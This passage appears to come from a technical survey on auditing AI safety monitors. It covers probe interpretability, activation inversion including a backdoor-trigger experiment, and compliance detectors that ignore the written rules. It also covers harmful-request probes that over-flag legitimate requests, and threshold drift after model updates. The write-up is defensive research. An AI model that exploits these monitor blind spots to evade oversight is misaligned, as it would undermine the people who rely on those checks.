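Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how this can mislead in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They studied single coordinates, or neurons, of the final hidden state of BERT, an early transformer language model. For neuron 221, the Quora questions that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated it most described events and began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. The neuron seems to have a clear meaning in each collection, but the meaning differs between them.

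Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set held a neuron's top-activating sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets, compared with 14% of the random sets. Across four collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

Random directions did just as well, with patterns in 82% of sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how the hidden states are arranged. Sentences on similar subjects lie close together, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to come from one cluster, and people readily see what those sentences share, whether or not the model uses the direction.

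A coherent set of top examples is weak evidence of what a probe detects. Researchers should search for top examples in several datasets and compare the results with those for random directions. For a deployed monitor, the most relevant dataset is the traffic it runs on, and examples near the threshold matter more than extreme ones because they show where it starts flagging requests. A pattern that holds only in this traffic can still be useful, as long as no one assumes it will hold when the traffic changes.

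### Models that write examples

A search can find only what a collection contains. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a language model to write suitable texts instead. They started from a copy of the model under study, Qwen3.6-27B, and proceeded in three steps:

1. They inserted a direction $v$ into the copy's residual stream at a placeholder token, scaled to the usual size of a hidden state.
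2. They trained the copy on pairs of directions and texts. Some directions were hidden states, paired with the text that had produced them, and others came from a sparse autoencoder, paired with their top-activating examples.
3. They used reinforcement learning to reward texts whose hidden states in the original model pointed along $v$.

The reward is the highest cosine over the tokens of the text $x$:

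$$\max_t \cos\big(v, h_t(x)\big)$$

No person or language model has to label anything, and anyone can check a text by running the original model on it.

Activation describers explain a direction in prose. De Schamphelaere and colleagues compare their method with a natural-language autoencoder, in which one model writes a description of a hidden state and another tries to reconstruct the state from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. Other describers, called activation oracles, learn from labelled examples to answer questions about a hidden state. Researchers can't check a description by running the original model, and they disagree about how much of it reflects the describer's own knowledge.

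The main comparison used steering vectors for known concepts. Some were differences between class means, and others came from training on pairs of statements. A judge model received eight texts from each method, except the Jacobian lens, for which it received a summary of the top tokens. It then chose the concept from ten candidates, so chance accuracy was 10%.

| Method | 334 differences of means | 119 trained vectors |
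|---|---|---|
| Written examples | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Jacobian lens | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Search of 10 million tokens | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Same model before training | 19.5% | 13.2% |

The first two methods are statistically tied. A single written example was enough to identify 93.7% of the concepts in the first set. The describer did better when the hidden state came from a question that depends on an unstated fact. Its descriptions named that fact for 82% of questions, compared with 50% for the written examples.

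The written examples also capture only part of a direction's meaning. When another model described sparse autoencoder features from these examples, its descriptions matched only 38% of the other texts that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on a search. For 6.5% of features, none of 64 attempts activated the feature. A narrow description of a monitor's direction could explain one kind of alarm well but miss the others.

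### Would this work on probe weights?

De Schamphelaere and colleagues mention probe weights in their introduction as one kind of direction that people want to interpret, but they report no tests of them in the main text. Their steering vectors are a poor substitute because most are differences between means, which can differ greatly from a probe's weights.

Their experiment with backdoors is a closer match. They fine-tuned the model to produce a hidden message after a trigger, using a small add-on with one vector that detects the trigger and another that writes the response. The detecting vector works much like a probe, since its dot product with the hidden state determines how strongly the add-on acts. Given this vector, the method named the trigger in 69% of texts for ordinary words such as "violin" and in none for three-digit codes. These figures use whichever sign of the vector worked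 better, and the 69% falls to 35% when both signs are included. Given the writing vector, the method named the message in 85% of texts for the word triggers and 21% for the codes.

The reward could also mislead readers about what a probe detects. In the two-coordinate example, the cosine between $w = (1, -1)$ and the hidden state $(s + n, n)$ reaches 1 only when $n = -s/2$, so a text that scores well must have a strong signal and unusually low formality. It might read as a casual request for something harmful, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the probe responds to casual language. If the reward used the difference between the means, $(1, 0)$, instead of $w$, the best text would have $n = 0$ and no unusual tone.

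Researchers could compare the texts written for the two vectors. Anything that appears only in the texts for the weights may reflect noise that the probe subtracts. To check this, they could change the tone of a real request and see whether the probe's score changes.

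## Auditing monitors and graders

The basic method of an audit is also to change one property of a text and check whether the score changes. Auditors need such tests because a score comes without written reasons they could inspect. Each test has to match the claim being audited, because a probe that ranks harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly may still ignore the policy it is supposed to enforce. Even a correct audit can become outdated when the monitored model changes.

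### Does the verdict depend on the rule?

Companies increasingly use guard models and probes to check outputs against written rules, such as limits on how long a business may keep personal data. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether these detectors use the rules at all. Their own difference-of-means probe uses the last token's hidden state and can be fitted with as few as ten pairs of compliant and violating cases. They tested it on OmniCompliance, a collection of regulatory cases from 20 domains. Each case has a rule and a scenario, and they removed a field that stated the outcome before running the probe. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.952.

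The researchers then changed the rules, refitted the probe and tested it again. Deleting the rule gave an AUROC of 0.955. Shuffling the rules within a domain or substituting rules from another domain gave the same result, and no domain showed a significant drop. Deleting the scenario instead of the rule lowered the AUROC to 0.563. Four larger models behaved almost identically.

This result partly reflects the dataset. Because the researchers refitted the probe each time, the test shows that the scenarios alone can predict the labels. A detector that did use the rule might also have performed just as well without it. A stricter test needs cases where the scenario alone doesn't determine the label.

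The researchers therefore paired each of 208 scenarios with one rule that permits the conduct and one that prohibits it. The original probe scored 0.502, about the same as guessing. New probes trained on these pairs reached 0.887, but they could have done so by recognising permissive rules and ignoring the scenario.

### Two rules and two scenarios

A crossed design removes both shortcuts. Each of 200 templates pairs two rules with two scenarios to make four cases. In one template, a bank has applied simplified checks to a dormant account holding $2,500, and each rule sets the balance below which this is allowed.

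| Rule | Retail account | Institutional account |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of $1,000 for retail, $5,000 for institutional | Violation | Compliant |
| Limit of $5,000 for retail, $1,000 for institutional | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule and each scenario appears once with each label, so neither alone predicts the answer. A detector that ignores the rule gives the same verdict on both cases that share a scenario, so it gets one of them wrong. It therefore never gets all four cases in a template right, whereas random guessing would do so for one template in 16, or 6.25%.

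| Detector | AUROC | All four cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.500 | 0% |
| Original probe, on three models | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Best probe trained on the crossed cases | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| LPG, a guard model that receives the rule | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge, immediate verdict | 0.507 | 0% |
| The same judge, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

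Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard have fixed categories of harm and never receive the rule, so they could not have passed. The results for LPG and the judge are more informative, because both had the rule in their input.

The only detector that did well was an ordinary language model that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Sadhu and colleagues tested it on 40 of the 200 templates, with one prompt, and report a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 85% for its success rate. The result shows that the cases are solvable, but not that reasoning models in general apply rules correctly or that written reasoning is the only way to do so.

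The crossed cases are also harder than many real policies, because a detector has to identify the type of account, find the matching limit and compare two numbers. A detector that fails at this might still apply a rule such as "do not give medical advice". The experiment shows that these fast detectors can't combine a rule and a scenario in this way, which is a narrower failure than ignoring all rules but still a serious one for a company that relies on them to enforce numerical limits.

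The position of the rule doesn't seem to explain the probe's failure. In the original tests, the scenario came last in each text, next to the token the probe uses. When the researchers put the rule last instead, the AUROC on OmniCompliance fell to 0.668.

### A correct citation and an unchanged verdict

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) comes closest to giving a reason for its verdicts. It is designed to apply any list of rules a user supplies. It processes the request in a few hidden vectors instead of written reasoning, then returns a verdict with the number of the violated rule, such as "unsafe, policy 3". Li, Zhao and Xiao present these citations as a way to keep the verdicts auditable.

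They had found that other models often fail to respond to changes in the rules. They deleted only the rule that a text violated, so the correct verdict became "safe". The language model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to apply custom policies, did so in only 36%.

Sadhu and colleagues ran a similar test on LPG. They took 200 violations from the crossed cases and added four unrelated rules to each. LPG flagged 182 of the violations.

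| Change to the list of rules | Correct response | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the violated rule | Change to safe | 44.5% |
| Replace it with the rule that permits the conduct | Change to safe | 7.1% |
| Reorder the rules | No change | 7.5% |
| Add more unrelated rules | No change | 2.7% |

Replacing the violated rule with its opposite changed LPG's verdict about as often as reordering the list, which should have had no effect. Deleting the rule had a much larger effect than reversing it, so LPG may mainly check whether some rule on the list covers the same subject. Yet LPG cited the position of the violated rule correctly in 91% to 95% of cases, so an auditor who looked only at the citations would conclude that it applies the rules.

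### Harmful requests and their harmless counterparts

Probes for harmful requests have a similar weakness. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) matched harmful requests with legitimate ones on the same topic and in similar wording, then tested five existing probes without changing their thresholds. The probes' AUROC fell from 0.996–0.999 on ordinary test data to 0.701–0.860 on the main set of 70 matched pairs. They still flagged at least 94% of the harmful requests, but also 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

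Within a pair, the harmful request scored higher in 83% to 93% of cases, which is better than the AUROC suggests. Suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 6 and 5 in one pair, and 4 and 3 in another. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but the AUROC is only 0.75 because the harmless request in the first pair outscores the harmful one in the second. With a threshold of 2, the monitor blocks all four requests. The probes contain some information about harm, but the topic affects the score more.

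Other types of probe trained on the same data blocked fewer harmless requests but detected only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. The original probes also rarely flagged the safe prompts in XSTest, a standard set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, so an auditor who used only that set would have missed the problem.

### Baselines for an impressive score

Sadhu and colleagues show that the usual baseline for AUROC, 0.5 for guessing, can be too low for judging a probe. On four of seven public compliance benchmarks, including OmniCompliance, a classifier that only counts words did so well that the benchmark can't show whether a probe detects anything more. On DynaBench, word counts from the conversation alone gave an AUROC of 0.982. On SafePyramid, the text of the rule alone was enough for at least 0.90. Word counts also scored 0.957 on the one benchmark with labels from human experts,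 so expert labels didn't prevent the problem. They scored only 0.574 on IFEval, where a program checks whether each response followed its instructions.

Even a detector that does receive the policy can score higher on such benchmarks when the policy is left out. LPG's AUROC on DynaBench was 0.681 with the correct policy, 0.687 with an unrelated one and 0.913 with none. The researchers suggest that the policy text leaves less room for the conversation in LPG's limited input.

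They applied the same standard to their own probe. They fitted it on ten of eleven collections of compliance and safety data, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each collection. The probe and word counts both averaged an AUROC of 0.728, but the probe did far better on OmniCompliance (0.783 against 0.523) and far worse on a set of legal questions (0.549 against 0.865).

Before the experiments, the researchers had also decided that the probe should beat the best simple baseline in at least 12 of OmniCompliance's 20 domains, but it did so in 11. The strongest baseline was usually a direction for positive and negative sentiment, fitted to film reviews, which had an average AUROC of 0.914. An earlier count gave 13 domains because the software had left out this baseline and a rounding error had let one domain pass.

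Random directions are an especially useful baseline for probes, because researchers often try a probe at every layer and keep the best one, which can make even a meaningless direction look good. If a random direction's AUROC varies between 0.3 and 0.7 across layers, the search will select a layer where it is near 0.7. When Sadhu and colleagues ran random directions through their own search over 17 layers, the average AUROC was 0.714. Their probe's 0.952 is well above that, but the margin is about half what it would be over the chance level of 0.5.

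A third check is to hold out whole datasets. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts. Many of the datasets contain only one of the two, so a probe can do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. For a Llama model, the probe's AUROC was 0.996 with a standard split, in which every dataset contributes to both training and testing, but 0.912 on datasets left out of training.

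### Does a label describe its output?

An analysis posted online in 2026 tested whether ArmoRM's 19 ratings match their names by comparing the ratings with people's choices between pairs of answers. A rating counted as valid if it was higher for the preferred answer in at least 65% of pairs and passed a significance test.

On 800 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, readability was the only one of the 19 ratings that passed. The helpfulness rating favoured the preferred answer in 43% of pairs. On RewardBench, 17 ratings passed. The author reports that 18 passed on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated each answer on five qualities. But four of the five accuracies given for those qualities are below 65%, so the stated criterion can't have applied there.

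Overall preferences are a poor test of whether a specific label is accurate. Suppose people prefer the shorter answer in 61% of pairs. A perfect measure of verbosity would then score the preferred answer higher in 39% of pairs. The analysis gives the same figure for ArmoRM's verbosity rating on Anthropic's data. In this example, the rating would fail the test because people dislike verbosity, even though its label is accurate.

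The paper's most useful test avoids this problem. It uses pairs of answers from HelpSteer2 that differ by at least two points on one quality and by at most one point on the others. The verbosity rating was higher for the more verbose answer in 95% of these pairs, and the complexity rating was higher for the more complex one in 86%, though there were only 35 pairs for complexity. The helpfulness rating was higher for the more helpful answer in 67% of its pairs, but the ratings for safety, harmlessness, engagement and instruction-following were each higher for that answer in 71% or 72% of the same pairs. The helpfulness rating therefore tracks helpfulness to some extent but doesn't isolate it from other good qualities.

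These results come from one person's analysis and need replication. The author used the first 800 pairs of Anthropic's data, which may not represent the rest. Some of the output names in the analysis, such as "engagement" and "relevance", aren't among the objectives in ArmoRM's documentation, so some outputs may be mislabeled. The five qualities from HelpSteer2 are listed there, which makes the targeted tests more credible. But ArmoRM learned those ratings from an earlier dataset with the same five scales, so the HelpSteer2 data is less independent than the author suggests.

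### Does an audit last?

Developers regularly update the models that probes monitor. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two language models, changed the models in 12 ways and tested the old probes on the new hidden states. Across 2,520 combinations of model, update, layer, task and training run, the results depended mostly on the type of update. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced the old probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases.

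Probes for private information were the most fragile, with such a drop in 57% of cases, and probes related to refusal were the least fragile, at 8%. Retraining the probes on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC, so the information was still present, but along a different direction. An explanation of the old direction, such as a list of its top examples, may no longer describe how the updated model represents the concept.

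AUROC can also stay the same while a monitor's decisions change. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. The monitor flags scores above 2. An update then shifts all scores by the same amount.

| Situation | False alarms | Harmful requests detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2.3% | 84.1% | 0.98 |
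| All scores rise by 1 | 15.9% | 97.7% | 0.98 |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.1% | 50.0% | 0.98 |
| All scores rise by 1, threshold moved to 3 | 2.3% | 84.1% | 0.98 |

The AUROC depends only on the distance between the two groups and their spread, and equals $\Phi(3/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.98$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 10,000 harmless requests a day, the first shift would raise daily false alarms from about 230 to about 1,590.

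Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found the same pattern in real models. They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then tested 16 public updates to the underlying language models and repeated the test for two of them on a second dataset. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. When the base version of Mistral 7B was updated to the instruction-tuned version, false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC fell by 0.0058, its largest change in any of the 18 tests.

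The opposite failure, missing harmful prompts, is harder to notice because fewer alarms may look like an improvement. After a later Mistral update, the share of harmful prompts detected fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. Duan's criteria, which use AUROC, would not have flagged any of the 18 cases.

Duan found large drops in AUROC after fine-tuning, but Shire and Kim did not, perhaps because they chose layers differently. Shire and Kim report results from the best layer for each original model, while Duan pools six fixed layers. At other layers, Shire and Kim also found drops of up to 0.106.

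A developer can check for a shifted threshold without new labels. Let $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ be the mean and standard deviation of the scores of stored harmless prompts before the update, $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ the values after it, and $T$ the threshold. If the scores are roughly normal, the false-alarm rate changes by the factor

$$G = \frac{1 - \Phi\big((T - \mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1 - \Phi\big((T - \mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}$$

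In the example, $G = 0.159/0.023 \approx 7$. Shire and Kim raised an alert when the estimate had at least doubled or halved. Across all the layers they tested in the first group of updates, this rule caught 92% of the cases where the real rate had changed that much and cleared 90% of the others. A rule based on AUROC caught 2%. Counting the stored prompts that exceeded the threshold worked about as well as the formula, catching 94% and clearing 89%.

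Resetting the threshold to match the stored prompts' new scores brought the false-alarm rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. But a new threshold can't help if the scores rank prompts less accurately than before. In the Mistral example, the detection rate was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the reset.

Duan tried a different repair, a linear map that converts the updated hidden states back to the old coordinates. Fitting it requires only unlabelled texts that both versions of the model have processed. It succeeded in all 111 cases that needed repair, though success only meant recovering half of the lost AUROC or bringing the AUROC above 0.70. Shire and Kim tested two versions of this repair at a fixed threshold. The AUROC stayed high, but the false-alarm rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests with one version and in 13 with the other. A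 developer who realigns a probe should therefore still reset the threshold.

Thresholds can also fail without an update. Sadhu and colleagues set their probe to flag 5% of compliant cases in one regulatory domain, then applied it to the others. The median false-positive rate was 7%, but it was at least 26% in the worst one-twentieth of combinations. In contrast, most guard models caught fewer than a quarter of the regulatory violations at their default thresholds, even when they ranked the cases well.

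### Locating and repairing a fault

When a monitor fails a test, an auditor may want to know which part of it is responsible. Fomin looks for features that are useful only because of one dataset. Let $w_j$ be the weight of SAE feature $j$ in a probe trained on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is left out. The feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

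If a feature's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.2 when one dataset is removed, its retention is 0.25, which suggests that the feature mainly identifies that dataset. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the most important features were shortcuts, depending on the model. Fomin multiplies each feature's contribution to a score by its retention, so that shortcuts count for less in the explanation. This changes the explanation but not the score. Fomin also tried standard methods for making the probe itself less dependent on datasets, but they didn't close the gap.

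Some faults can be reduced directly. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that guard models had learned to treat a surface cue as a sign of safety. Suppressing a few attention heads and MLP neurons cut the resulting failures by about 79% while broadly preserving normal performance.

### An audit procedure

An auditor can run these tests in the following order. An outside auditor can carry out the early steps even on a monitor that returns only scores.

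1. State the claim so that a result could contradict it. "The probe detects cyberattacks" is too vague. "The probe flags requests to break into a network, passes requests to secure one, and flags at most 1% of ordinary traffic" can be tested. This step requires the policy and a description of how the developer uses the monitor, but no access to the model.

2. Build minimal pairs, which differ only in the property that should matter. For a written policy, cross two rules with two scenarios. For a reward model, compare answers to the same prompt, and include pairs that test for values it may have inherited from its base model. The auditor must be able to submit texts and see the scores. Verdicts alone are enough to count changed decisions, but they hide any movement that doesn't cross the threshold. A few hundred pairs are usually enough to find a large failure: LPG's 13 changed verdicts out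 of 182 give a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 12%, far below the 100% that the rule change required.

3. Add baselines. A word-count classifier needs only the labelled texts, and the auditor should test it and the monitor on datasets left out of training where possible. For a probe, also put random directions through the same search over layers and settings. This requires the monitored model's hidden states.

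4. Test causes by intervening. Editing a text and scoring it again shows which of its properties affect the score, and works without internal access. Claims about components or directions require the model's weights, or at least a way to change its activations during a run. Direct attribution can suggest components to examine, but patching should confirm them. In steering tests on a probe, use the difference between class means instead of the probe's weights.

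5. Check the threshold on the kind of traffic the monitor handles. The auditor needs the threshold and a sample of ordinary requests to measure false alarms, and labelled harmful requests to measure detection. Low rates require large samples. If the true false-alarm rate is 1%, a sample of 1,000 harmless requests will usually give a result between 0.4% and 1.6%, and a sample of 10,000 a result between 0.8% and 1.2%. A grader that only ranks answers has no threshold, but if its scores are used in training, the auditor should check their spread instead.

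6. Repeat the tests after every update to the monitor or the model it watches. This requires the stored texts, their old scores and access to the new version, preferably before release. Scoring the harmless texts again is the quickest check, and the developer can reset the threshold if the false-alarm rate has moved. The minimal pairs still need another run, because a new threshold can't make a score depend on a rule that it ignores.
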